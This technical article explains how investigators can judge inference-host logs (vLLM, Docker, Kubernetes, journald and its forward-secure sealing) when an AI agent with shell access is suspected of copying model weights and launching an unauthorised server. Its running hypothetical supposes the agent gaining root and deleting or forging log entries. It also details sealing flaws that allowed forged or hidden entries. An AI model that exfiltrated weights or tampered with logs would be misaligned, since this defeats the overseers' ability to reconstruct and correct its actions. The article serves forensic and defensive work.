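# Can inference-host logs be trusted when the suspected AI agent had a shell on the machine?

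## What an inference host records when a model starts, and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model chooses. These often include shell commands on a Linux machine, and the harness usually writes a transcript of the commands. Some agents work on inference hosts, the machines that run trained models and answer requests to them. An agent with a shell on such a host may be able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and start the copy as an unauthorised server. If someone later accuses the agent of this, the first evidence is normally the launch entry, the record a host writes when an inference server starts and loads a model. But because the log is on the same machine, the agent may have deleted a launch entry or written one for a server that never ran.

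The later discussion uses the times in this invented example. At 02:10 UTC, an inference server starts on a host and loads a copied model. An agent already has a shell there as an ordinary user. At 02:37, the agent becomes root, the Linux administrator account, which can change almost any file or setting on the host. Investigators arrive at 09:00. If a record of the launch was sent to another machine before 02:37, it left the host before the agent had the power to alter it. If the record stayed on the host's disk, the agent could have altered it at any time in the six hours and 23 minutes before investigators arrived. The example assumes that the agent became root at 02:37, but in a real case investigators would have to establish that time from a record the agent could not have changed.

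### From the start-up line to the disk

The inference server produces the earliest text about a launch. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, first logs its version and the model it has been configured to serve. This line reads `vLLM server version ..., serving model ...`, although vLLM can instead print a logo with the same two values beside it. The server then logs every setting that differs from the default, checks its arguments and opens a network port. After that, it builds the engine, which loads the model's weights into memory. Once the engine is ready, the server logs `Starting vLLM server on` and an address.

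The server therefore logs "serving model" before it has loaded anything, and a launch that fails soon after on a bad argument leaves the same line. The line with the address is better evidence of a completed load, because the server logs it only once the engine is working. Between these two lines, the engine normally logs the path it is loading from, how many seconds the load took and how much memory the model occupies.

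These records do not identify the model very well. The opening line contains the name or path that somebody passed to vLLM, but no fingerprint of the weights. If the agent copied a restricted model into a directory called `test`, the entry would contain `test`.

Other servers log different messages in a different order. In *server.cpp*, the main file of the open-source server llama.cpp, the web interface starts before the model loads so that it can answer health checks in the meantime. An open port on such a host therefore does not prove that a model has loaded. After the interface starts, the log shows `loading model`, `model loaded` and `server is listening on` with an address. llama.cpp also has a router mode, in which the process that receives requests logs that it will not load a model itself. It passes the requests to other server processes, so an investigator who reads only the router's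 output will not see the model load.

The llama.cpp loader prints more about the weights file. Sample output in the documentation of LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, includes the file's full path, its count of 339 tensors (arrays of numbers) and the architecture label `qwen2`. These details are more useful than a bare name, but the label comes from metadata inside the file, which anyone who can write to the file can edit.

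Whoever starts the server also decides how much it prints. vLLM reads its minimum log severity and output stream from the process's environment variables, and vLLM's *Logging configuration* describes another variable that replaces the default logging setup with a custom configuration file. The vLLM lines quoted above all have "info" severity, so a server configured to print only warnings would leave none of them, and nobody would have to alter a log afterwards. The timestamps on these lines give the month, day and time to the second, but no year or time zone.

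By default, vLLM sends its log lines to an output stream and does not open a log file, so where the lines end up depends on how someone started the server. A plain shell command may redirect the stream straight into a text file. The server process is then the recorder, the component that writes the record, and the file normally belongs to the account that ran the command. If the command doesn't redirect the stream, the lines are lost when the terminal closes.

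In a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel), the container software usually does the recording. Docker's *JSON File logging driver* says that Docker by default captures everything a container writes to standard output and standard error, the two text output channels that Linux gives every program. Docker's background process, the daemon, stores each line in a JSON file with a timestamp and the channel's name. The example timestamp includes the year and time zone (UTC), which the vLLM line lacks. These files are meant only for the daemon. They are stored on the host, outside the container, and reading them directly requires root access, as Inventive HQ's *Where are Docker container logs stored* notes.

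If the server runs as a system service, its output normally goes to the journal kept by systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions. The journal daemon, journald, stores the server's text and adds fields such as the process ID, the user account, the path of the executable and the command line. The names of these fields begin with an underscore, and the program that sends the message cannot alter them. journald also records when it received each entry, using both the wall clock and a clock that only runs forward, so a reset of the wall clock can show up as a mismatch between the two.

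An inference server often splits into several processes. According to systemd's documentation, output from these child processes carries the credentials of the parent that opened the connection to the journal. A log line about loading weights may therefore show the parent's process number even though a child loaded them.

All these records depend on what the server printed. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts every process itself, so its audit subsystem can record a program's path, its arguments and the account that ran it even if the server prints nothing. An administrator must first have set a rule covering program starts. A separate daemon usually writes the audit records to disk. journald can also collect them, and systemd marks those entries as coming from the audit subsystem. An audit record is good evidence that a program started, but it does not show whether the model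 finished loading.

A process's recorded parent also does not always lead back to the agent that started it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) watched four open-source agents with a monitor attached to the kernel. When an agent asks Docker to start a container, the Docker daemon creates the new processes, so they appear under a different parent from the agent's own. The team had to extend its monitor to Docker's commands to catch them. If the 02:10 server ran in a container, its absence from the list of the agent's child processes would not rule out that the agent started it.

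The remaining record is the harness's transcript, which is weak on many agents. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple JSON log that a malicious tool can overwrite. They then tested whether an attacker who could only send messages to an agent could get its log file altered. The attack succeeded at least once in three attempts on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed in all three on Nanobot. It worked on NemoClaw even though NemoClaw runs its agent inside a restricted container. Because a human attacker asked for the tampering, these tests are evidence that agents can alter their logs, but little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

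### Four levels of access

"The agent had a shell" can mean very different things. What matters is which recorders and files the shell could reach, and when.

| Access | What it can alter or suppress | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user in a container | The output of servers it starts; text files its account can write to | The container log, journal and audit log on the host |
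| Root in the container | Any file in the container, including the server program | The same host records, if the isolation holds |
| Root on the host | Every log file on the host; the settings and programs of the recorders; the clock | Copies already on another machine |
| Control of the collector or of a recorder | Whatever that component stores, and whatever it writes from then on | Copies that someone else holds |

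An ordinary user has more influence than the table's top row might suggest, because the user controls the source of the text. They can start a server that prints nothing, or run a script that prints a convincing start-up line for a server that never existed. systemd stores the false line without checking its text, but it also attaches details about the sender that the user did not write. These details help the investigator, because a false vLLM line from a shell script is recorded with the script's process and executable.

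In an ordinary configuration, root in a Linux container can change everything inside the container and nothing outside it. Linux builds containers from namespaces, which, as Pirch and colleagues describe, can give a group of processes its own process numbers, network, mounted directories and user accounts. But some operators mount host directories into the container or let it send commands to the Docker daemon, and an agent with root in such a container may be able to gain root on the host with little extra effort. Investigators should read the container's configuration before they accept that the agent had root only inside it.

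Root access on the host removes most of the local protection. Pirch and colleagues list three defences for operating-system logs: strict permissions on the log directory, an attribute that allows a file to grow but not to change, and mandatory access control, a set of system-wide rules that individual users cannot override. These work well against ordinary users, but root can normally reset permissions and remove the attribute, and the access rules hold only if root cannot rewrite them. journald's guarantee about its underscore fields covers programs that send messages to the journal, but not someone who edits the journal's files on disk.

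A collector is a separate machine or service that receives log messages from hosts. Root on a host does not give control of the collector, so in the constructed case the agent could not alter or delete a launch entry that reached the collector at 02:10 unless it also broke into the collector. Messages that arrive after 02:37 may be false even if the collector is intact, because the agent controls the host's recorders from then on and the collector stores whatever they send.

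### Integrity, completeness and the tools for checking them

A log entry has integrity if it has not changed since the recorder wrote it, and a log is complete if the host recorded and kept every event of the relevant kind. A log with perfect integrity can still lack the 02:10 launch, because the server printed nothing or because rotation (the routine deletion of old log files) removed the entry. An accuser who relies on a launch entry needs that entry to have integrity, while a defender who relies on the absence of one needs the log to be complete, which is usually much harder to establish.

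A log is tamper-evident if an investigator can detect later changes to it, but this does not prevent the changes. Someone with root access can still delete the whole file, and the investigator would then know that something is gone but not what it contained.

Most tamper-evident designs rely on hash functions. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same value, any edit almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value. Suppose a machine outside the host stored the hash of the log file as it stood at 02:15, and investigators recompute the hash over the same stretch of the file at 09:00. If the values match, the 02:10 entry is the same as it was at 02:15. A hash stored beside the log on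 the same disk would not help, because the agent could edit the log, compute a new hash and replace the old one.

If the weights file is still on the disk, investigators can also help identify the model by comparing the file's hash with that of the original. A match is very strong evidence of an exact copy, but a mismatch proves little. Converting the weights to another file format or to lower numerical precision produces a completely different hash, even though the model behaves much the same.

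A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The recorder computes a short tag *t* from the message *m* and the key *k*, written *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and stores the tag with the message. Anyone with the key can check the message by recomputing the tag, but it is not feasible to produce a valid tag for an altered message without the key. The tag can therefore be stored on the same disk as the log, where a plain hash would be useless. This protection depends on where the key is kept. A recorder that tags its own entries needs the key on the host, and root on the host can generally read it. For this reason, some systems replace the key at intervals and erase the old one. If the host in the example used one unchanging key, a valid tag on the 02:10 entry, checked at 09:00, shows only that someone with the key produced the tag, and the agent could have had the key from 02:37 onwards.

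## Text logs and container logs that rotate

Most text logs have no hashes or tags, so only file permissions protect a start-up line in a plain file. On many hosts, routine rotation eventually deletes the line even if nobody tampers with it. An investigator who checks at 09:00 and finds no launch entry therefore has to work out whether an entry from 02:10 would still have been there.

### How logrotate replaces a file

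On most Linux hosts, a program called logrotate rotates plain text logs. If an inference server writes to `server.log`, logrotate normally renames that file to `server.log.1`, after moving any existing `server.log.1` to `server.log.2` and so on. It then creates an empty `server.log`. Renaming does not affect a program that already has the file open, so the server keeps writing to `server.log.1` until it receives a signal to open the new file. According to Debian's *LOGROTATE(8)*, logrotate can delay compressing the old file by one cycle for programs that go on writing to it. An entry missing from `server.log` may therefore be in `server.log.1`, and `server.log.1` may contain lines written after the rotation, so neither is a sign of tampering.

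Some programs cannot reopen a log. For example, when a shell command redirects a server's output into a file, the shell opens the file and the server inherits it. For these programs, logrotate can copy the contents to `server.log.1` and then cut the original file to zero length, while the server keeps writing to the original. Any line the server writes between the copy and the cut is lost. Debian describes this gap as "a very small time slice", so it could explain a missing launch entry only if the rotation happened within moments of 02:10. Investigators can check this in logrotate's state file, which records when it last rotated each log.

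This copy-and-truncate mode can also leave what looks like a crude deletion. If the shell opened the file for ordinary writing rather than appending, the server keeps writing from its old position after the truncation. The file then begins with a long run of zero bytes.

An administrator can set logrotate to limit old logs by number, size and age. By default it keeps no old files, so unless someone changes that setting, it deletes the old log at each rotation. It checks the age limit only when it is about to rotate that log, so an old file can outlast its limit if the server logs little. A log can also grow past its size limit, because logrotate normally runs once a day. A server that writes 4,000 bytes a second produces about 346 MB between daily runs, even if the configured limit is 100 kB.

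logrotate can also email a log to a chosen address before deleting it. Investigators should look for this setting early, because the mailbox may contain a file that the host no longer has.

### Defaults for containers and the journal

Container logs usually have their own rotation. According to Docker's *Configure logging drivers*, the default driver (the component that stores a container's output) is `json-file`. Docker sets no size limit for it, so the file never rotates and the launch entry stays near the top for as long as the container exists. Operators often add a limit to stop the file from filling the disk. If they set only a maximum size, Docker keeps one file, because that is the default number. New settings apply only to containers created afterwards, so the limits in Docker's current configuration may not be the ones that applied to the 02:10 server. Docker's *Local file logging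 driver* describes another driver, `local`, which keeps five files of 20 MB for each container.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, leaves rotation to the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine. The defaults in Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* are 10 MiB per file and five files per container. The kubelet periodically checks the files, rotates any that have reached the limit and signals the container software to open a new one. It compresses older files but not the most recently rotated one, because other programs may still be reading or writing it, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-2411*, the design proposal for this feature. Some platforms use different defaults, such as 100 MB per file on Gardener, software for running many Kubernetes clusters.

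journald enforces its own limits whenever it extends a journal file. Debian's *journald.conf.xml*, the settings manual for systemd 259, gives a default maximum of 10% of the file system, capped at 4 GiB. journald also tries to leave 15% of the file system free, again up to 4 GiB. By default it deletes old entries to save space and not because of their age. The host's services share this space, so one that logs heavily can push out another's launch entry.

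The journal may also be stored only in memory, where restarting the host erases it. For years, the default setting was `auto`, which stores the journal on disk if the directory `/var/log/journal` exists and in memory otherwise. Debian (2020) began creating the directory automatically, and systemd made disk storage the default in version 259 (*CHANGES WITH 259*, 2025). A host with an older version of systemd may still keep its journal in memory, depending on its distribution. A missing directory on a Debian host is worth investigating, but it does not prove tampering, because an administrator may have removed it and Debian's updates would not recreate it.

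journald also drops messages from a service that writes too quickly. The default limit is 10,000 messages in 30 seconds for each service, and journald multiplies this by up to six depending on free disk space. With 50 GB free, for example, the multiplier is five and the limit is 50,000. A server that logs 20 lines a second writes only 600 in that time. Unless the service has a lower limit of its own, it would have to write at least 10,000 messages within half a minute before journald dropped its launch entry. journald would then log how many messages it had dropped. If the journal has neither the flood of messages nor this notice, rate limiting is an unlikely explanation.

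### How long the 02:10 entry lasts

Assume that the server runs under Kubernetes with the default limits and handles 20 requests a second. It logs one line per request, and each stored line takes up 200 bytes. The time until the files are full is then:

- Total space: 5 × 10 MiB = 52,428,800 bytes
- Rate of writing: 20 × 200 = 4,000 bytes a second
- Time to fill: 52,428,800 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 13,107 seconds, or about 3 hours 38 minutes

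The launch entry is near the start of the oldest file, which the kubelet deletes at about 05:48, when the fifth file is full. By 09:00 the entry has been gone for more than three hours, although nobody has tampered with anything.

Operators normally read container logs with `kubectl logs`, which shows only the latest file. The first file fills after about 44 minutes, so from about 02:54 the command no longer shows the launch entry. The entry remains on the host's disk for almost three more hours, but investigators need the files themselves, which are in `/var/log/pods` by default.

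With the same traffic, other configurations give very different results:

| Recorder and limits | Launch entry deleted at about |
|---|---|
| Docker `json-file`, default settings | Never, while the container exists |
| Docker `json-file`, 10 MB limit and no number of files set | 02:52 |
| Kubernetes, default settings | 05:48 |
| Docker `local`, default settings | 09:07 |
| Kubernetes, five files of 100 MB | 12:53 the next day |
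| journald on disk, 4 GiB limit | Up to 12 days later |

The journald figure is a maximum because journald adds its own fields to every line and other services use the same space. With Docker's `local` driver, the investigators would arrive only seven minutes before the entry was deleted.

These times also depend on traffic, and an unauthorised copy may receive far fewer requests than a production server. At one request a second, the default Kubernetes files would take about three days to fill, so rotation would not explain why a 02:10 launch entry was missing at 09:00. Investigators can estimate the real rate from the surviving lines. They should also check how far back the log goes, because rotation deletes whole files, oldest first. If the surviving files run continuously from 01:00 to 09:00 but have no launch entry at 02:10, rotation did not remove it.

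Someone who can send requests to the server can deliberately fill its log to force rotation, even without access to the log files. The surviving files would then cover an unusually short period and contain unusually many requests.

### Other innocent causes

The server may never have logged the line. Like vLLM, journald discards messages below a minimum severity. By default it stores every level, according to CS50's *journald.conf, journald.conf.d, journald@.conf*, a copy of an older settings manual. An administrator can raise the minimum so that journald stores only warnings and errors, which would exclude vLLM's start-up lines and every other "info" line. If other "info" lines from the same start-up survive, this setting probably doesn't explain the missing line.

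A crash can also destroy lines that the server has already produced. Many programs hold output in their own memory and write it to a file in blocks, so killing the program loses the last block. This is less likely with vLLM, because Python's standard logging passes on each line immediately. The operating system also holds recent writes in memory before putting them on disk. These writes survive a server crash but can be lost if the machine loses power. By default, journald forces ordinary messages to disk only every five minutes, although it does so immediately for messages marked critical or worse. If the host lost power at 02:13, the 02:10 entry might never have reached the disk.

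Container logs often disappear with their container. When someone removes a Docker container, Docker deletes its `json-file` log too. When a container restarts under Kubernetes, the kubelet keeps only one terminated container and its log by default. If the 02:10 server crashed and restarted twice, the log of the first start may therefore be gone, although each restart should have produced its own launch entry. Kubernetes can also evict a pod (a group of containers that it starts and stops together) from a machine, for example when memory runs short, which removes the logs of all the pod's containers.

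A full disk affects plain text logs and journald differently. A text log stops growing, and the server may keep running without logging. journald stops taking up more space but doesn't delete its existing files to make room for other programs. If the disk isn't writable at all, journald stores entries in memory, where they are lost at the next restart. A full disk usually affects many programs at once, so other logs on the host should contain errors or gaps from the same period.

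### What someone with write access can change

Anyone who can write to a plain text log can delete a line, change the model name or timestamp in it, add new lines or replace the whole file. Ordinary text logs have no sequence numbers or integrity checks, so an edited file is as readable as the original. If the agent had redirected the server's output into a file of its own, it could have edited the launch entry at any time after 02:10. If Docker or the kubelet kept the log, the agent could normally have edited the entry only after 02:37.

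Careless edits often leave traces in the text. If someone removes only the line with the model's name, vLLM's other start-up lines still show that a server started. Docker's JSON log adds its own timestamp to each line, alongside the one in vLLM's text, so a forger who changes only one leaves a mismatch. Rotation can remove the start-up lines and leave later requests in place, so a log with answered requests but no start-up lines does not alone show that somebody deleted them.

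Saving the edit can also leave a trace. Many text editors save by writing a new file and giving it the old name. The server keeps writing to the original file, which it still has open, so the visible log stops at the time of the edit even though the server is still answering requests. The original stays on the disk until the server closes it, and investigators can sometimes recover it.

Linux also records when a file's contents last changed and when the file or its properties last changed. The owner can set the first time to any value. The kernel sets the second from the system clock, so an ordinary user cannot choose it. Neither is much help with a log that is still in use, because the server's next line updates both. They are more useful for a rotated file, which nothing should still be writing to. If the last line in `server.log.2` is from midnight but the file's contents changed at 02:50,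 somebody probably changed the file after the server had finished with it. Renaming a file can also update the time that the kernel controls, so investigators need to compare that time with the rotation schedule.

Someone with root access can avoid or remove most of these traces, for example by changing the system clock. A file that looks normal is therefore weak evidence about what happened after 02:37.

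### The append-only attribute

On Linux, an administrator can also make a file append-only with the command `chattr +a`. The kernel then lets programs add data to the end of the file but prevents them from overwriting, shortening, renaming or deleting it, even if they run under the owner's account. If an administrator had set the append-only attribute before 02:10, the agent could not have removed the launch entry as an ordinary user. It could still have added false lines if its account had permission to write to the file.

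Root on the host can normally clear the append-only attribute. Setting or clearing it requires a kernel privilege called `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE`, which root on the host normally has and ordinary users lack. From 02:37, the agent could therefore have cleared the attribute, edited the file and set the attribute again, leaving the file marked append-only as before. Docker doesn't give containers this privilege by default, so root inside an ordinary container can't clear the attribute.

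The append-only attribute is awkward to use with rotation because logrotate cannot rename or shorten a file that has it. An administrator who wants both needs a script that clears the attribute before each rotation and sets it on the new file afterwards. The log lacks this protection in between, and the new log never gets it if the script fails to set the attribute.

The simple JSON logs that most agents keep often lack even this protection. Pirch and colleagues compared the logging of four agents with that of operating systems and found no such safeguards in OpenClaw, IronClaw or Nanobot, and only partial ones in NemoClaw. Their tampering attack on Nanobot failed, but this may be weak evidence about its log's security, because the team had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach and is off by default. The study left out coding agents, which the team considered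 more tightly controlled, so the finding may not apply to them.

In all four agents, the controls on file access run with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. If the harness and the agent's shell commands use the same account, any permission that lets the harness write its transcript also lets the agent edit it. Pirch and colleagues recommend giving write access only to the harness and storing the log in append-only or tamper-evident form. Separate accounts would have protected the transcript only until the agent became root at 02:37.

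## The systemd journal and forward-secure sealing

File permissions and the append-only attribute stop protecting a log once the agent is root. Forward Secure Sealing, an optional journald feature, can still reveal changes to older entries. At fixed intervals it adds a message authentication code to the log, replaces the secret key and erases the old one. An agent that became root at 02:37 could read the key in use then, but not the key journald used at 02:10, so it could not forge records authenticated with that earlier key. Cryptographers call this property forward security.

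Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed the idea for logs in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a similar scheme for a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine shares a starting key k₀ with a trusted computer. After each log entry, it replaces its key with a hash of that key. In simplified form:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

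Anyone who has a key can compute the later ones, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards and recover an earlier key. The trusted computer still has k₀, so it can recompute every key and check every tag.

### How journald seals a file

An administrator sets up sealing with `journalctl --setup-keys`, which generates two keys. journald keeps the sealing key in a file on the host and uses it to produce tags. The administrator keeps the verification key somewhere else, usually by scanning a QR code with a phone, as Jędrzejewski-Szmek explained to other Fedora developers in *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*.

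The verification key has to stay secret because journald uses MACs, where anyone who can check a tag can also produce one, unlike digital signatures, where the verification key can be public. journald's verification key can be used to derive the sealing keys for every epoch, past and future. If the agent found that key on the host, a valid seal would not show that the logs were unaltered. Some systems keep the key there. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*, part of the documentation for a security-focused computing platform, gives a verification command that reads the key from the system's own storage. Investigators of such a system would first have to establish whether the agent could have read that file.

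journald divides time into epochs, fixed intervals that each have their own key. An epoch lasts 15 minutes by default, and Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023), use the same interval in their description of the scheme. When an epoch ends, and before journald writes any entry from the next one, it takes three steps:

1. It computes an HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, over what it has added to the file since the previous tag.
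2. It appends the result to the file as a new tag, together with the epoch's number and the tag's own sequence number.
3. It computes the next sealing key and erases the old one.

If mⱼ is the new section of the file, i is the epoch and j is the tag's sequence number, the tag is:

tⱼ = HMAC(kᵢ, mⱼ ‖ j ‖ i)

The symbol ‖ means that journald joins the pieces into one message. HMAC applies the hash function twice:

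HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here H is SHA-256, a and b are fixed public constants, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. With SHA-256 alone, someone who knows H(k ‖ m) can compute H(k ‖ m′) for a longer message m′ that begins with m, without knowing k. The outer hash prevents this, which is particularly useful for a log because logs grow by adding text at the end.

The HMAC covers the text of each message, the fields journald attached to it and the time journald received it. It leaves out the parts of the file that journald has to change later, such as the links that make searches fast. systemd's *Journal File Format* therefore requires a verification program to check those parts separately. journald also adds a tag when it stops, for example at shutdown, but it keeps the key because the epoch has not ended.

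A single tag can cover many entries. The server in the earlier rotation example logs 20 lines a second, or 18,000 in 15 minutes. If someone changes one of those lines, the tag for the whole section fails, and the failure does not show which line was changed.

### Why an auditor needs to jump to an epoch

With the hash chain above, an auditor who wants the key for one epoch has to compute every key before it. At 15 minutes per epoch, that means 35,040 steps for a log that is a year old. The investigators in the example may only want to check 02:00 to 02:15, and rotation may already have deleted the older files. In *Practical Secure Logging*, Marson and Poettering (2013) designed a seekable sequential key generator, which lets the auditor compute the key for a chosen epoch without computing all the earlier ones. journald uses this generator.

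The generator repeatedly squares a number. During setup, the computer picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get N. The host stores N and a current value xᵢ, but not p or q. In each epoch it derives the key from these values, and at the end of the epoch it moves on to the next value:

kᵢ = H(N, i, xᵢ)

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² mod N

"mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The host then erases xᵢ. To recover xᵢ from xᵢ₊₁, the agent would have to compute a square root modulo N, which is as hard as finding p and q. N has 1,536 bits by default in journald, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that size built from two large random primes.

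The auditor's verification key contains a short seed from which a computer can regenerate p, q and x₀. Anyone who knows p and q can compute φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), and a theorem of Euler's then gives a shortcut to any epoch:

xᵢ = x₀ᵉ mod N, where e = 2ⁱ mod φ(N)

For example, take p = 23 and q = 47, so N = 1,081 and φ(N) = 22 × 46 = 1,012, and start from x₀ = 4. A host that squares ten times gets 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64, 853 and 96. The auditor computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, takes the remainder after dividing by 1,012, which is 12, and then computes 4¹² mod 1,081, which is also 96. With a 1,536-bit N, the auditor's method takes roughly 1,500 squarings and some other multiplications, and hardly more for an epoch ten years after setup than for one a year after.

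Marson and Poettering also define what it means for the generator to be secure. An attacker receives the host's state from epoch m and a string that is either the key from an earlier epoch n or random bits, and has to guess which. The attacker may ask for the keys of any other epochs first. The attacker's advantage is:

| Pr(answers "real" when the key is real) − Pr(answers "real" when it is random) |

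The generator is secure if this difference is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. Marson and Poettering prove that theirs meets this standard as long as factoring is hard. The standard rules out even partial knowledge of an old key, which could make that key's tags easier to forge. Their later paper, *Even More Practical Secure Logging*, proposes a generator with a tree structure, but journald uses the one based on squaring.

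Erasing the old sealing key does not help if a copy survives, and Dörre and Ottenhues point out that secure erasure is itself a difficult problem. If a backup or virtual-machine snapshot from 02:05 contains the sealing key file, anyone who can read that copy can compute the key that journald used at 02:10. Investigators should find out whether such copies exist and whether the agent could have reached them.

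### Which entries the seal protects

Suppose that the epochs on the example host begin on the quarter-hours. The seal protects an entry if at least one epoch has ended between the entry and the moment the agent became root. With both times in minutes after midnight, s for the entry and r for the agent's root access, the condition is:

⌊s ÷ 15⌋ < ⌊r ÷ 15⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For the 02:10 launch entry, s is 130 and the left side is 8. If the agent became root at 02:37, r is 157 and the right side is 10, so the entry is protected. If it became root at 02:12, r is 132 and both sides are 8, so the entry is not protected.

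| Agent becomes root | Seal protects entries before | 02:10 launch entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:12 | 02:00 | Unprotected |
| 02:16 | 02:15 | Protected |
| 02:37 | 02:30 | Protected |

The seal only makes the entry tamper-evident, so the agent can still delete or damage it.

From 02:37 the agent can also compute every later key. It could rewrite an entry from 02:31, six minutes before it became root, or invent one for 02:50, and both would have valid tags. After removing the agent from the host, the administrator has to generate new keys, because journald would otherwise go on using keys that the agent can compute.

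An administrator can choose shorter epochs during setup. With one-minute epochs, the 02:10 entry would already be sealed when the agent became root at 02:12. At 64 bytes each, 1,440 tags a day take up only about 92 kB, compared with about 6 kB at the default 15-minute interval. Entries from up to a minute before the break-in would still be exposed, instead of up to 15 minutes. Other systems narrow this gap further by sealing each message immediately.

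The seal does not show that an entry was true when journald wrote it. If the agent had printed a false start-up line from a script at 02:10, journald would have sealed it at 02:15 like any other entry, along with the details that identify the script. Sealing also does not cover records that bypass the journal, such as a launch entry in Docker's default `json-file` log.

### Three checks that verification lacked

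systemd's documentation promised only that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". Dörre and Ottenhues, who work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, turned this into a precise definition. An imaginary attacker first chooses which messages the host logs and at what times. In epoch b the attacker breaks in, receives everything on the host, including the current sealing key, and produces a replacement journal J′. If J is the real journal, the attacker wins when both of these conditions hold:

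- Verify(J′, b − 1) = pass
- Read(J′, b − 1) ≠ Read(J, b − 1)

Verify checks the journal up to the last epoch that ended before the break-in, and Read returns the messages an auditor would see from that period. Sealing is secure if no realistic attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. The definition excludes epoch b, when the break-in occurs, because an attacker with the current key can always forge that epoch. For earlier epochs, it requires completeness as well as integrity, because deleting a message changes what the auditor reads.

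journald failed this test in three ways. Each problem has a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. None of them involved breaking the key generator or HMAC. The tags were sound, but the verification program did not check enough of what surrounded them.

**Forging past entries (CVE-2023-31439).** Every entry sealed with the key of epoch i should have a time s within that epoch:

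start(i) ≤ s < start(i + 1)

Verification rejected entries that were too new for their key, but it did not properly reject entries that were too old. In the example, the agent has the key for 02:30 to 02:45. It could use that key to tag a false launch entry dated 02:10, and the entry could still pass verification. The agent could change any earlier entry in the same way, so sealing did not reliably protect even epochs that had ended before the break-in.

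To demonstrate the flaw, Dörre and Ottenhues ran journald in isolation and moved its clock forward to avoid waiting for epochs to end. They then ran an attack program that altered a copy of the sealed journal. The attack met both conditions they required for success: systemd's own verification passed up to at least the same time as before, and the displayed log was different.

CVE-2023-31438 let someone cut entries from the end of a sealed log without verification detecting it. journald did not write a tag for an epoch without entries, and verification did not require a tag for every epoch, so a truncated log looked the same as one that ended in a quiet period. Verification also could not determine whether a tag was the last in its epoch, because journald can write several tags in one epoch if it stops and restarts.

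An investigator can partly make up for this by checking the timestamps for gaps. Dörre and Ottenhues note that epochs without entries are very rare unless the machine is suspended. If a busy inference host has no entries from 02:00 to 02:30, the gap is suspicious even if verification passes.

**Hiding entries from filtered views (CVE-2023-31437).** The HMAC does not cover the journal's search links, and some of the separate checks on those links were also missing. NIST's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the effect as sealed messages that do not appear in some views. A search for services whose names begin with `vllm` could omit the launch entry, even though it remains in the file and appears in a complete listing. Another missing check allowed a filtered search to include unrelated entries. Investigators should therefore read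 the whole journal for the relevant period before relying on a filtered search.

Dörre and Ottenhues also found that most output formats, including the default, display the sender's timestamp instead of journald's own when an entry has both. Verification compares only journald's timestamp with the epochs. The `verbose`, `export` and `json` formats avoid this substitution, so they are better for a dispute about exactly when a launch happened.

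### The developers' response and the fixes

Dörre and Ottenhues reported the problems to systemd's security contact on 18 January 2023. By their account, the developers confirmed on 7 February that they were investigating, then replied in March that none of the findings was a security vulnerability, including the one that allowed forged entries. The correspondence ended on 20 March without an agreed action. NIST marks CVE-2023-31437 as disputed and says the vendor "reportedly" sent this denial. The entry contains no technical argument for the developers' position.

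In a longer version of their paper, *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues write that systemd 255 includes their patches for the forging and truncation flaws. NIST links one of the CVE records to systemd pull request 28885, and the next request, 28886, is probably the other patch. Dörre and Ottenhues do not list their patch for filtered views among those merged, so it is safest to assume that this flaw remains in current versions. They also prove that a corrected sealing scheme meets their definition and write that journald has used this scheme as its basis since version 255. The proof covers the scheme's design and does not rule out mistakes in journald's code.

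Debian and Ubuntu label the same flaw in contradictory ways. In September 2026, Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* still listed systemd 257 and 262 as vulnerable to forged entries, although both are newer than 255, and described the problem as "unimportant" and disputed by systemd's developers. Ubuntu marked its packages as not affected because the developers disputed the report, according to Vulners' *UB:CVE-2023-31439*, a copy of Ubuntu's notice. Neither label appears to come from testing the packages. Dörre and Ottenhues wrote the patches and name the release that contains them, so their account is better evidence than either label. A security scanner that relies on these labels could give the wrong result on both distributions.

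The forging fix is easier for investigators to use than the truncation fix. It changes only the verification program, so they can copy a journal from a host running systemd 252 and check it on their own machine with version 255 or later. The truncation fix also changes what journald writes. A newer verification program cannot require a tag for every epoch in a file from an older journald, because the older version wrote no tag for epochs without log entries, even when nobody had tampered with the log.

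Other programs that read sealed journals may not make the same checks. The sealing code in Docs.rs' *sdjournal 0.1.15*, an independent journal reader, checks for gaps between epochs if the file's header indicates that journald sealed every epoch. It does not compare each entry's time with the epoch of its key, so a pass from that code alone would not rule out a forged 02:10 entry.

### How often sealing is available

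journald's `Seal` setting is on by default, but it has no effect until an administrator generates the keys. A standard installation has no keys, so most hosts probably have no seals. An administrator must also have created them before the incident, because keys set up at 09:00 say nothing about a launch at 02:10.

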